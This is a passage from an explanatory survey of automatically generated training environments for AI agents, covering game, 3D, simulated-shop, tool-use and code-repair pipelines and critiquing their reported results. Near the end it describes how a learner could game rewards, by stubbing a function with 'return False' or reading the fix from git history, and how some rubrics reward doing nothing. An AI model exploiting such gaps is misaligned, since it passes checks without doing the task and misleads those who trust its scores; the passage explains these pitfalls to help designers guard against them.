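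The exception is Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, which Zhang and colleagues also trained by supervised fine-tuning. They collected 800 examples per world from stronger models playing the same six worlds. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 17.5% to 25.1%, while the best rewriting method reached 24.8%. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning, so although AutoEnv's worlds have reward functions, the paper doesn't show that a policy can learn from them.

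The main finding of the learning experiments is that a fixed method helps less as the environments become more varied. The best method raised the score by 8 points on six environments, from 35.0% to 43.0%, but by only 3 points on all 36, from 39.4% to 42.4%. However, the two experiments also used different models (DeepSeek-V3.1 for the six environments and Gemini 2.5 Flash for all 36) and different sets of methods. The method behind the 8-point gain kept every version with a good trade-off between reward and cost, and the larger experiment included no method of that kind. Methods that keep only the highest-scoring version gained at most 5.8 points on the six environments, so a fall from 5.8 points to 3 is a fairer comparison, though the models still differ.

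The larger experiment provides better evidence, because each method helped a lot in a few worlds and did little or even harm in many others. Picking the best of four methods separately for each world raises the average to 47.8%. This is an upper bound, since each method is picked after its score is known, which favors lucky runs. It is still plausible that an agent needs different improvements for a trading game than for a maze.

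### Why the misleading worlds scored higher

Eight of the 36 worlds are "inverse", meaning that their wording contradicts their rules. For example, poison might restore health and water might reduce it. The seven models averaged 40.7% on the inverse worlds and 34.9% on the ordinary ones, although one would expect the inverse worlds to be harder.

Zhang and colleagues took three ordinary worlds and reversed only what SkinEnv displays, leaving the rules and rewards the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 68.8% on average. In a grid world, the display swapped the symbols for floor and wall. Gemini worked out the swap after walking through an apparent wall, but it did not find the treasure within 40 steps. In a picture-completion task, the display showed each colour as 15 minus its true value. When neighbouring pixels were marked 15, Gemini kept writing 15 where the right answer was 0, although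 the environment reported an error each time.

Misleading words therefore seem to make a world harder. Scores were probably higher on the inverse worlds because the generator made those worlds simpler in other ways. Their code averages 414 lines, compared with 469, and they offer slightly fewer actions. The figure of 68.8% is only a rough estimate, since it comes from three worlds and one model. But the experiment shows why comparing groups of generated worlds by their labels is risky. The generator may have varied the difficulty along with the label, and changing one layer at a time avoids this problem.

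### Translating slow environments into fast ones

Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, start from an existing program instead of a theme. By their account, simulation typically takes 50 to 90% of the time in reinforcement learning. They had a coding agent based on Gemini 3 Flash Preview rewrite slow simulators in Rust, a fast compiled language, or in JAX, a library that can run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a GPU. The rewritten version has to behave like the original, because a small error in the rules or the physics can build up over thousands of steps. There are four levels of tests:

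1. Property tests check one component at a time. In a robot simulator, for example, the matrix that describes the distribution of mass has to be symmetric.
2. Interaction tests check that the components produce the right results together.
3. Rollout tests run 100 episodes in both versions with the same random seeds and the same actions, and compare every observation, reward and ending. Games have to match exactly, while the physics simulator may deviate by up to 0.001.
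4. Policy transfer tests take a policy trained in one version and run it in the other, in both directions. A trained policy reaches situations that random actions rarely produce, so it can expose errors that the rollout tests miss.

When a test fails, the agent repairs the code and tries again. The small tests matter most for complicated programs. With rollout tests alone, the agent could not get HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, to work in 42 rounds. It could detect that the motion was wrong but could not identify the faulty equation, so it kept patching other parts of the code. Adding property and interaction tests immediately exposed errors such as a wrong sign in a force term, and the agent finished in five rounds. For the simple game Pong, rollout tests alone were enough.

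| Environment | Starting point | Cost of the agent | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Optimized C code | $0.05 | 42 times, in training |
| EmuRust, a Game Boy emulator | The emulator PyBoy | $0.43 | 1.5 times, in training |
| HalfCheetah | The physics simulator MuJoCo | $3.26 | 1.04 times the speed of MJX, Google's GPU version of MuJoCo |
| TCGJax, a Pokémon card game | Rules from official web pages | $4.98 | 6.6 times that of the Python version, in training |
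| PokeJAX, Pokémon battles | More than 100,000 lines of TypeScript | About $6 | About 22,000 times, in training |

All five environments cost less than $10, although the figure for PokeJAX is extrapolated from five of its roughly 30 modules. These costs exclude the time of the people who wrote the prompts and designed the tests. PokeJAX is much faster than the original mainly because it runs tens of thousands of games in parallel on a GPU, replacing a server for human players that ran at 681 steps per second.

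Karten and colleagues report that all five environments passed the policy transfer tests. The evidence for PokeJAX is strong. Policies trained in the original won 31.3% of their battles against a scripted opponent in both versions, and policies trained in the translation won 40.6% in both. The HalfCheetah result is less convincing. Two versions count as equivalent if their average returns can be shown to differ by less than 100. Policies trained in the translation averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in MJX, a difference of 107, so on the published numbers this test should have failed. Policies trained in MJX averaged more, about 1,390 in both versions, but the results vary so much between runs that this may be chance.

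The speed comparison with MJX shows that an agent can write code that runs as fast as expert engineers' code, but not that the environment is good for learning. An environment that gave the same reward for every action could run just as fast, and a policy would learn nothing in it. A faithful translation is only as good for learning as the original, so its whole benefit is speed. With a policy of 200 million parameters, the translated single-agent environments took up at most 4% of the training time, so speeding them up further would save little time.

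TCGJax is different because there was no trainable environment to translate. The team first produced a Python version of the card game from the published rules and then had the agent translate it into JAX. Rollout and transfer tests check only whether the two programs agree with each other, so they could miss a misreading of the rules that both share. An early attempt used rules from a different trading card game, a mistake caught by property tests and a check of the rules.

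### Reading old games and writing new ones

*Octax* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) found that writing a game with a known scoring rule is easier than finding the scoring rule in someone else's game. Octax runs existing arcade games for CHIP-8, a virtual machine from the 1970s, on modern GPUs. To turn one of these games into an environment, someone has to find where it stores the score and how it signals the end. Pong, for example, stores both scores in one memory slot as a two-digit number, so 32 means 3 to 2 and the learner's reward is 3 − 2 = 1.

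Radji and colleagues had written such functions by hand for 21 games. They gave GPT-4o-mini the games' code and checked whether it came up with the same functions. It matched 12 of the 21 score functions (57%) but only 4 of the 21 termination functions (19%). It did well when the score was stored in a single slot and often failed when the end of the game depended on a combination of conditions, such as losing all lives or completing a level. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, it could not run the games, and a function that differs from the handwritten one may also be valid, so the result is a low estimate of what models can do. It still suggests checking the termination function separately, because a correct score is of limited use if the episode continues after the game is over.

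Radji and colleagues then reversed the process and had Claude Opus 4.1 write a new game called Target Shooter, in which the player moves a crosshair to hit targets. Claude revised the code in response to compiler errors until it worked, and the pipeline also generated the score and termination functions. The game has three levels, with static targets, targets that disappear after a while, and moving targets with a time limit. Unlike AutoEnv, this study used reinforcement learning. Policies trained with PPO reached returns of 10, 9 and 8 on the three levels and took longer to learn the harder ones. Policies can evidently learn from these generated rewards, and the levels Claude meant to be harder were harder for the policies, although one simple game is a small sample.

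In *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes each game as a single JavaScript file, which people can play in a browser and a policy can use for training. Browsers are far too slow for reinforcement learning, so PlayTrain runs the file in a small JavaScript engine with its own drawing code, which is 117 times faster. Training ran at an average of 1.07 million steps per second across 24 games on a machine with four H100 GPUs and 92 processor cores. The games are clones of eight Atari games and 16 games from ProcGen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels.

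The automatic check in PlayTrain replays one random sequence of actions in two copies of a game and requires identical images. All the generated games passed at the first attempt. The check confirms that a game is reproducible, but a game that nobody can win could still pass. People find such faults by playing the game, then describe them to the model in plain language. They can request variants in the same way, such as Breakout with three balls or Frostbite set in a jungle.

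Twenty people also played eight of the generated games for 100 seconds each. On six of the games, at least one of two training algorithms reached the average human score. This took about a million steps on Flappy Bird and 81 million on a clone of the ProcGen game CoinRun. So in most of these games, a policy can learn from the reward, and the task is not trivial.

Truong and colleagues aim to reproduce the core mechanics and "the spirit of the originals", and they compare the clones with the originals on speed, which doesn't show whether both teach the same skills. The clones ran 2.25 times as fast as the ProcGen originals during training and 5.81 times as fast as the Atari ones, but since the games aren't identical, part of the gain may come from simpler content. Running clone-trained policies on the original games, as in the transfer tests for PokeJAX, would show how much of the training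 carries over.

### Three-dimensional scenes

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) applies the same idea to realistic 3D worlds. Its coding agent, SimCoder, uses the commercial game engine Unreal Engine 5 to build scenes such as a medieval street. A script checks whether objects overlap or float in the air, and a model that can read images compares screenshots with the request. If the same kind of failure recurs, SimCoder writes a reusable tool or a set of instructions to prevent it in later scenes.

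In a test on nine scenes, a plain coding agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for quality. Adding ready-made tools for placing objects raised this to 0.45, checks and revision then raised it to 0.55, and the growing library raised it to 0.76. The largest single gain came from the initial tools, which people supplied. People also made the underlying engine and its 3D models, so SimCoder builds worlds from existing parts more than AutoEnv does.

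All the tasks involve navigation. SimCoder picks a start and a goal on the walkable part of the map. The engine can confirm that a path exists, and success depends on the final distance to the goal, so there is little room for grading errors. The learners are language models that store lessons from their attempts in a memory. With this memory, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 0% to 14.6% on finding objects in new scenes, and Qwen3.5-27B improved from 22.6% to 31.6%.

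Another experiment varied the number of training scenes from 1 to 30 but kept the total at 200 episodes. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose by 5.5 points. This is more direct evidence of the value of generated environments than any measurement of speed, because only the variety of scenes changed. The experiment doesn't show whether training on 30 scenes built by people would have worked better or worse.

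*SimWorld Studio*, like the text-based system GenEnv, adjusts the difficulty to the learner. It has eight levels, each with longer paths and more obstacles than the last, and SimCoder raises the level once the learner succeeds often enough. On the navigation benchmark SimWorld-MMNav, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 50% of cases before practice, 72% after practice at a fixed level, and 90% after practice at rising levels. The fixed level was the fourth easiest, so some of the 18-point difference may come from practising on harder tasks rather than from the gradual increase in difficulty. Judging by its name, the benchmark also appears to belong to the same family of simulators, so it is a limited test of transfer.

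The learner's weights did not change in these experiments. After each round, the learner wrote rules based on its failures, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it, and added them to its instructions. *SimWorld Studio* offers a standard interface for reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether gradient updates would benefit as much as learning from written rules did.

### A language model in place of the program

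In the shop example, when the model calls `get_shipment` for order 1042, the result comes from a database. A second language model could generate the result instead, so no one would have to program the shop. This second model would receive a description of the shop, the conversation so far and the latest call, and write a result that gives 9 March as the arrival date.

Zhang and colleagues cite two systems of this kind from 2025. Chen and colleagues present DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, and Yuetai Li and colleagues present Simia in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. In both systems, a strong model replaces an existing environment, so agents can train on simulated rollouts that take few resources to generate.

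Environments simulated by a language model are easier to build and access. If a task needs a tool for changing a delivery address, the model can improvise one from a single line of description, whereas a programmer or coding agent would have to write and test it. Training also doesn't disturb a live website or require thousands of accounts. But the simulation takes a lot of compute, because each reply requires a model call. At 200 tokens per reply, matching PlayTrain's 1.07 million steps per second would take more than 200 million tokens per second. The relative difference in compute is smaller when the learner is also a language model, since generating its own text already takes a lot of compute.

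The greater difficulty is consistency. A database returns the same delivery date however often the learner asks. A language model may give 9 March in one reply and 2 March in another, and then order 1042 is no longer late. Suppose that 1% of replies contradict something earlier. In a rollout with 20 replies, the chance of at least one contradiction is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and with 50 replies it is about 39%. The simulating model may also be too obliging. If the learner refunds an order that doesn't exist, a program returns an error, but a model might play along and confirm the refund. A policy trained on such replies would learn that invalid calls work.

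GRPO adds a further complication, because it compares several rollouts of the same task. If the simulating model invents delivery dates during each rollout, order 1042 may be late in one and order 1043 in the next. A learner that refunds order 1042 both times gets a reward of 1 and then 0, so the update favours the first rollout even though the learner did the same thing in both. Fixing the orders and dates before the rollouts begin would prevent this. Storing them in a small database would also stop the model from changing them partway through a rollout, but someone would have to write that part of the environment as a program.

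Errors in a simulated world are also harder to trace. Truong and colleagues object to neural world models, networks that generate an environment directly, because nobody can inspect or edit them. The objection applies less to a language model, because its instructions are in plain text, but it still has no explicit rules to look up. Anyone who reads InterDimension's reward code can see that it ignores losses. To find a similar fault in a simulated shop, a reader would have to notice a pattern across many transcripts.

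If the simulated system really exists, the policy transfer test from environment translation is a more direct check. The policy trains on the language model's replies and then attempts the same tasks in the real system, which is needed only for evaluation. A large drop in success would show that the policy had learned something about the simulating model that isn't true of the real system.

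## Databases, tools and tasks for tool-using agents

A database avoids the contradictions of a simulated shop, but somebody has to fill it and write the tools that let a model access it. In *Agent-World*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B collected the data, wrote the tools as Python functions and created the tasks for almost 2,000 environments.

### From a server listing to a working environment

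The pipeline starts from about 2,000 themes drawn from three kinds of documents. The first kind describes servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software, and comes from an online directory called Smithery. The second is tool documentation from open datasets, and the third is product requirement documents, in which companies set out what a piece of software should do. Each theme therefore comes with a list of functions intended for a real product.

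For each theme, an agent searches the web for suitable data, turns it into files, and enlarges them over several rounds. *Agent-World* argues that the web already holds plenty of structured data, so there is no need to have a language model make it up, as earlier systems did.

The team's published examples suggest that finding real data on the web works for some themes and not for others. One environment holds the real titles, authors and abstracts of ten well-known research papers, and another holds app-store listings for Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp. But people rarely publish their calendars or mailboxes, so the calendar environment has a synthetic schedule of 34 meetings, and the mail environment has 2,000 synthetic messages and a public collection of Enron emails. In another example, the model has to assess a reported Slack message, "What, you want to smell my shoes better?" The agent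 did find this text on the web, but it is a sample from Slack's developer documentation and teaches the model little about how people use Slack.

Next, a coding agent writes the tools and their unit tests, small programs that call a tool and check the result. In the research-paper environment, `get_local_paper_metadata` takes a paper's number, opens the matching file, picks out lines such as "Authors:" and returns them as a record, or raises an error if the file is missing. The pipeline keeps a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests, and drops any environment left without a tool or a test. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, about ten each.

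The tools are less varied than their number suggests. The app-store environment has 18 tools, each of which opens one fixed file, e.g. `get_google_play_details_tiktok`. A few functions that take the app's name as an argument could replace them all.

Most of the tools in the examples also only read data. In five of the six environments the team describes in detail, the model cannot change anything. In the sixth, a hotel service, one of the six tools adds a booking to a file. The MCP catalogue behind the mail environment lists 25 tools, including ones for sending and moving mail, but the generated version has only eight, and none of them can send or move mail. Six examples are a small sample, and other environments do allow changes, such as an online shop that processes returns. Still, a model trained in environments like the six described would mostly practise finding and combining information.

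### Writing the question backwards

The first way of making tasks uses a graph that connects tools which could sensibly follow one another. An edge can connect tools with a strong dependency, where one needs something the other returns, tools with a weak dependency, or independent tools. A random walk starts at one tool and repeatedly moves to a neighbouring one, favouring edges with higher weights. This produces a sequence of tool calls, and a language model then writes a question that the sequence answers.

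This example uses the food-delivery environment with made-up weights and data. The walk starts at `list_user_orders`, which has edges to `get_product_by_id` (weight 3), `get_store_by_id` (3), `get_weather` (1) and `list_stores` (1). The weights add up to 8, so the walk moves to `get_product_by_id` with probability 3/8 and to `get_weather` with probability 1/8. One possible walk follows.

1. `list_user_orders` for customer 17 returns one delivered order, for product 31 on 3 January 2025.
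2. `get_product_by_id` for product 31 returns the name "mapo tofu" and store 8 as the seller.
3. `get_store_by_id` for store 8 returns a rating of 4.6 and an address in Chengdu.
4. `get_weather` for Chengdu on 3 January returns 8 °C and light rain.

The model uses this sequence to draft a question, the correct answer and a rubric (a list of grading criteria). It then rewrites the question to remove hints about the tools: "Customer 17 complains that a delivered meal was cold. What was the dish, how is the restaurant rated, and what was the weather in its city that day?" The rubric requires the reply to contain mapo tofu, 4.6, 8 °C and light rain, and a learner gets a reward only if it meets all the criteria. To make tasks harder, the pipeline lengthens the walk and follows more of the weak and independent edges, so that one tool's output reveals less about which tool to use next.

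Because the answer comes first, the tools can certainly reach it. But the question may be ambiguous. If customer 17 had received two orders, the question would have two reasonable answers, and the rubric would accept only one. The walk may also combine facts that nobody would want together. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) object that this method often produces low-quality tasks, and that a task can have several valid solutions, so the original sequence is a poor standard for judging others. The second objection does not apply here because the rubric checks the reply, not the calls, so a learner who skips a step by reading the city from the delivery address still gets the reward.

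### Letting a program compute the answer

*Agent-World* uses a second method for questions that a single chain of tool calls cannot express, such as "In which city did customers spend the most per order on rainy days?" GPT-OSS-120B first writes the question from descriptions of the tools and data. It then writes a Python program that solves it, and repairs the program if it crashes. For the question above, the program would go through every customer, list the delivered orders, look up the weather for each order, average the totals by city and return the city with the highest average. The program's output becomes the official answer. The model then writes another program to check a learner's answer or the final state of the database.

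Because the question is written before the answer, the main risk is that the reference answer is wrong. A program that searches for "rain" but misses "light rain" may run without errors and return the wrong city, and the grader would then fail every learner that answered correctly. DeepSeek uses a similar method with an additional restriction, described below. Whichever method produced a task, the pipeline keeps it only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts.

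All the resulting tasks take at least seven turns, and the average is over 20 according to the paper, or over 15 according to the *Agent-World* announcement. They are hard even for ByteDance's commercial model Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, which solved most of them only once in ten attempts. At a pass rate of 10%, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of GRPO groups, which leaves nothing to learn from in those groups, and a small model would do worse. This may be why training doesn't start with reinforcement learning.

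### Training and main results

The learners are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open models from Alibaba, and their training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 transcripts of an internal version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 solving generated tasks. The second is GRPO on 5,000 tasks, or about 2.5 per environment. Each GRPO step uses 32 tasks with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the tasks takes about 156 steps and produces 40,000 rollouts from the learner.

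The team reports results on 23 benchmarks but concentrates on three:

- MCP-Mark has tasks in file systems, GitHub, Notion, a web browser and PostgreSQL databases.
- BFCL V4, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, covers tool calls of many kinds, including web search.
- *τ²-Bench* (2025) simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company.

The team also tested models that other groups had trained in generated environments, including EnvScaler; Agent World Model (AWM), by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026); and *ScaleEnv*, which designs tools and databases from scratch, tests them and assembles them into tasks. The table's last column is the simple mean of the three customer-service scores. For Agent-World's own models, this mean is lower than the average the team reports, for reasons explained below.

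| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench, simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| AWM-8B | 2.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 5.6 | 47.6 | 37.9 |
| ScaleEnv-8B | not reported | not reported | 38.5 |
| Agent-World-8B | 8.9 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 3.4 | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Agent-World-14B | 13.3 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the generator | 4.7 | not reported | 55.0 |
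| GPT-5.2 High | 53.1 | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 73.2 | 84.8 |

Agent-World-8B outperformed every other 8B model on all three benchmarks with scores. It also beat GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that wrote its training tasks, on MCP-Mark and roughly matched it on τ²-Bench. A learner can therefore overtake the model that wrote its tasks, at least when it also learns from a stronger teacher.

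The main results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that the models consistently outperform strong proprietary ones. Four proprietary models (GPT-5.2 High, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0) score higher than Agent-World-14B on all three benchmarks. These scores date from April 2026, when the paper came out, and don't measure the gap to later models.

The claim that the 14B model competes with the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 is also doubtful. The 14B model scores 55.8 on BFCL V4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 54.1, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gets only 34.9% on one group of basic function calls where the untrained Qwen3-8B gets 90.2%. Such a large gap in favor of a much smaller model suggests a problem with the format of DeepSeek's calls more than a lack of ability.

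Agent-World-8B's gains are concentrated in web search and databases. Its web search score on BFCL V4 rose from 7.0 to 47.0. Web search makes up one fifth of the overall score, so this contributed 8 of the 11 points the model gained overall. Its score on basic function calls fell from 90.2 to 83.3. On MCP-Mark, the PostgreSQL scores are mostly multiples of 1/21, which is consistent with a test of 21 tasks, so the model's improvement from 4.8% to 19.1% means it solved four tasks instead of one. The 14B model solved eight. On GitHub, Notion and the browser, both models scored between 3.6% and 4.4%, or about one task each. The larger gain on PostgreSQL makes sense because the models were trained on databases.

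The gains extend to the other benchmarks but are often smaller there. On Claw-Eval, a test of AI assistants, the 8B model scored 30.5%, compared with 25.6% for plain Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports better results in programming and web research, with no loss in mathematics.

### The averages on τ²-Bench

The τ²-Bench averages that the team prints do not follow from the scores next to them. Agent-World-8B scored 72.8 in retail, 50.9 in telecom and 40.0 for the airline, and the mean is

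(72.8 + 50.9 + 40.0) / 3 = 54.6

but the latest version of the paper and the *Agent-World* project page both give 61.8. For the 14B model, the mean is 60.9 and the printed average is 65.4. The rows for EnvScaler, ScaleEnv, AWM-8B and all the plain Qwen3 models match simple means.

Weighting by the number of tasks does not explain the difference. τ²-Bench has 114 retail, 114 telecom and 50 airline tasks, so the weighted averages would be 57.9 for the smaller model and 62.9 for the larger one. Weighting does explain the one clear exception among the baselines, AWM-14B, which has a printed average of 39.0 and a simple mean of 37.6. The mean of retail and telecom alone comes closest, at 61.85 for the smaller model and 65.3 for the larger one. The airline domain, where both models did worst, may have been left out of the calculation by mistake, but this is a guess.

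The project page gives a third figure for the 14B model, 50.5 after the last round of training, in a separate table that covers successive rounds. The latest version of the paper changes this to 65.4 in the table but still gives 50.5 in the text.

Any of these figures would put Agent-World ahead of the other generators, but the correction matters for the comparison with larger models. The team writes that the 8B model outperforms Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters and scores 58.5. The 8B model's simple mean is lower, at 54.6.

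### An environment that resembles the benchmark

One of Agent-World's example environments, an online shop called Ecomm MCP Server, has a lot in common with τ²-Bench. In the example, the model finds a customer by name and postcode, looks through four orders and returns three items from a delivered one. *LifeMem* (2026), a paper about memory for agents, reproduces a transcript from τ²-Bench's predecessor, τ-bench, in which the same kind of return is made with the same tools, down to the names `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, `get_order_details` and `return_delivered_order_items`. The identifiers also have the same form, with customers called `anya_sanchez_9707` in one and `omar_anderson_3203` in the other, and orders numbered #W4442043 and #W6067464.

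The environment is therefore probably a copy or close imitation of the benchmark's shop. This could easily happen by accident, since an agent that collects server listings and tool datasets from the web will also find published benchmarks. If the shop was among the training environments, part of the retail score measures familiarity with its particular tools and data. Compared with plain Qwen3-8B, Agent-World-8B gained 38.8 points in retail, 32.9 in telecom and 13.5 in airline. The overlap cannot explain all of the improvement, because the telecom gain was also large. Training again without the shop would show how much it contributed. Outsiders would need the environments to do this, but the *Agent-World* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face linked no models or datasets.

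### Does performance grow with the number of environments?

The team's main argument for generating so many environments is that test scores rose as they trained with more of them. They trained with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and measured the average score on four tests: PostgreSQL tasks, web search, multi-turn tool calls and airline customer service. The average rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large improvements between 10 and 500 environments and smaller ones after that.

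Training starts from plain Qwen3-8B, which scores 4.8, 7.0, 35.4 and 26.5 on the four tests in the main results, an average of 18.4. Unlike this model, the finished one was trained on the 40,000 transcripts from ByteDance's stronger model, so its gain of 20.1 points appears to combine the effects of imitating a better model and of reinforcement learning in generated environments. The main results don't include a model with supervised training only, which would separate the two effects.

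If every trained model had learned from the same 40,000 transcripts, we would expect the curve to jump sharply between 0 and 10 environments, but the team describes the marked jumps as coming later. Perhaps the transcripts for each point came only from the environments counted at that point. More environments might then also have meant more transcripts and tasks, and the curve would show the combined effect of all three.

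The average gain also depends on the choice of tests. The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for 10 of the 20.1 points. The other three tests improved by an average of about 13 points.

A cleaner experiment would keep the number of transcripts and tasks fixed and change only how many environments they come from. SimWorld Studio's experiment with 3D scenes did this by keeping the number of episodes constant. Agent-World's curve shows that the whole recipe works better at full size than at a small one, but not how much of the improvement comes from the variety of environments.

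### EnvScaler's shops without a web

In EnvScaler, which shares several authors with Agent-World, Song and colleagues start from two existing collections of tool-use tasks instead of searching the web. A language model picks out tasks, such as cancelling an order, that imply a system with a memory, and infers what that system must be. The environments' realism comes from the original tasks and the model's general knowledge.

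The model then plans the data, rules and tools, and writes them as one Python class. The data become variables, and the tools become functions that read or change them. To test the class, one agent makes 100 tool calls without seeing the code. Some are deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another agent reads the code and judges whether each result was right. Song and colleagues keep an environment if at least 85% of the calls pass. This left 191 environments, a tenth as many as Agent-World has. They average 18.6 tools each, about 8 of which change the data, so learners get more practice at carrying out transactions than in most of Agent-World's detailed examples.

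For each task, a model first fills the environment with data and only then invents a problem that fits it. It breaks the goal into conditions and writes a small function to test each one at the end. The reward is the share of conditions that hold:

reward = (number of conditions met) / (number of conditions)

This scoring method accepts any route to the right result and gives credit for partial success, but it can also reward doing nothing. In the shop from the first section, the conditions might be "order 1042 has a full refund" and "no other order has a refund". The second condition is true from the start, so a model that makes no calls gets 0.5. A model that refunds all three orders also gets 0.5, because it meets only the first condition.

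Qwen3-8B has room to improve on these tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, it averaged 57.8 out of 100 when given the full instructions upfront, or 69.4 when only the best of eight attempts counted. When it had to get the details from a simulated user, the average number of steps rose from about 14 to 26.

Song and colleagues also began with imitation, training on about 9,000 transcripts that Qwen3-30B produced in 140 environments, then used the remaining 51 environments for reinforcement learning. In Agent-World's tests, this raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 11.7 points on τ²-Bench, 7.2 on BFCL V4 and 3.2 on MCP-Mark. Agent-World-8B gained more, but it had over four times as many transcripts, from a different and probably stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that environments built from web data are better than ones a model invents.

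### Other generators and the value of depth

Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues, relies more on invented material. Models write everyday scenarios, databases and code for 1,000 environments, with about 35 tools each. That is more environments than EnvScaler has and more tools per environment than either EnvScaler or Agent-World. Yet in Agent-World's tests, AWM-8B, the model trained on these environments, gained 8.2 points on τ²-Bench and nothing on the other two benchmarks. The number of environments and tools alone evidently doesn't predict the gain, but the training methods also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the environments.

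*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a pipeline much like Agent-World's. An agent receives a category such as travel planning, collects or generates data, and writes tools for it. It then writes a simple task with a solution and a checking function, and makes the task harder step by step, adding tools if necessary. The solution may call the tools and compute with their results, but may not read the database directly. This guarantees that a learner with the same tools can solve the task. The pipeline produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

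DeepSeek's experiment also avoids the main problem with Agent-World's curve. DeepSeek started with a model that had already had supervised training and applied reinforcement learning only on the generated tasks. This raised the model's scores on τ²-Bench and MCP-Mark substantially, while reinforcement learning on code and search tasks alone did not. The result is better evidence that models learn from generated tasks through reinforcement learning, but it comes from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and may not carry over to one with 8 billion.

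| System | Source of realism | Where the state is kept | Gain on τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World* | Server listings, product documents, web data | Data files and databases | 28.4 points (8B model, simple mean) |
| EnvScaler, by Song and colleagues | Existing tool-use tasks, model knowledge | Variables in a Python class | 11.7 points (8B model) |
| Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues | Scenarios written by a model | Database | 8.2 points (8B model) |
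| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Task categories, web or generated data | Database in a sandbox | Clear gain over the supervised model |

Generating environments can cost so little that their value for training matters more than their price. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) produced 1,040 environments for about $80, or 8 cents each, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of one of AutoEnv's text-based worlds.

*Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft, addresses this for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. For the same subject areas, training in shallow imitations of websites lowered accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%, while training in deeper imitations raised it from 80% to 85% in one case and from 48% to 65% in another. Repairing one faulty environment raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%. That gain of 22.3 points is about as large as the one Agent-World reports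 for going from no environments to 1,978, though the tests are different.

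## Turning code repositories and terminals into training tasks

Creating programming tasks requires less invention than creating an online shop, because a code repository already contains a working program, often with tests, and a history of changes that includes repairs. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users report faults as "issues" and developers propose fixes as "pull requests". The 2023 benchmark SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems for language models, each built from an issue and the pull request that fixed it. Most of the systems below have scores on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these problems that people checked. Some of its tests still contain errors, which the next section covers.

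### From a bug fix to a graded task

Suppose the shop's repository contains this function:

```python
def is_late(promised, delivered):
    return delivered >= promised
```

A user reports that an order delivered on its promised date appears as late. A developer changes `>=` to `>` and adds a test for this case. A pipeline can turn the repair into a task in four steps:

1. It copies the code from just before the repair into a Docker container, an isolated system that a computer can rebuild from a list of instructions (a Dockerfile). It then installs the right version of Python and the libraries the code needs.
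2. It finds the command that runs the tests, here `pytest -v`.
3. It sets up a parser, a small program that turns the printed output into a list of test names and results.
4. It adds the developer's new test to the old code and runs all the tests, then applies the repair and runs them again.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair | Use in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_same_day` | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass: shows that the bug is gone |
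| `test_six_days_late` | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass: shows that nothing else broke |
| `test_one_day_early` | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| `test_live_tracking` | Fails | Fails | None, because it needs an internet connection |

The pipeline keeps the task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. The learner receives the old code and the user's report, and gets a reward of 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes at the end. Without pass-to-pass tests, the learner could earn this reward by replacing the body of the function with `return False`. No order would then count as late, so `test_same_day` would pass. But the pass-to-pass test `test_six_days_late` would fail, so the reward would be 0.

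In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to build Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 tasks. The median task has two fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests. The container also holds the repository's history, which may include the repair. A model could find it with `git log --all`, so Zhao and colleagues delete all later history before the model starts.

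### Installing the software automatically

Installing the projects took the most work in making SWE-bench, according to *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025). A project's requirements are scattered across user instructions, package lists and build scripts, which may be out of date or contradict one another. Installing a newer version of one library can also break another.

For SWE-smith, an agent had up to 100 steps to install each repository and run its tests. A person then spent about seven minutes per repository checking the instructions and one minute on the parser. This took 17 hours for 128 repositories, out of 20 hours of human work in the whole project. Zhao and colleagues had an agent do the whole job, and a language model turned its commands into a Dockerfile. To save compute, they built environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. They tried each remaining pull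 request in the environment closest to it in the project's history, and discarded the pull request if the tests failed there.

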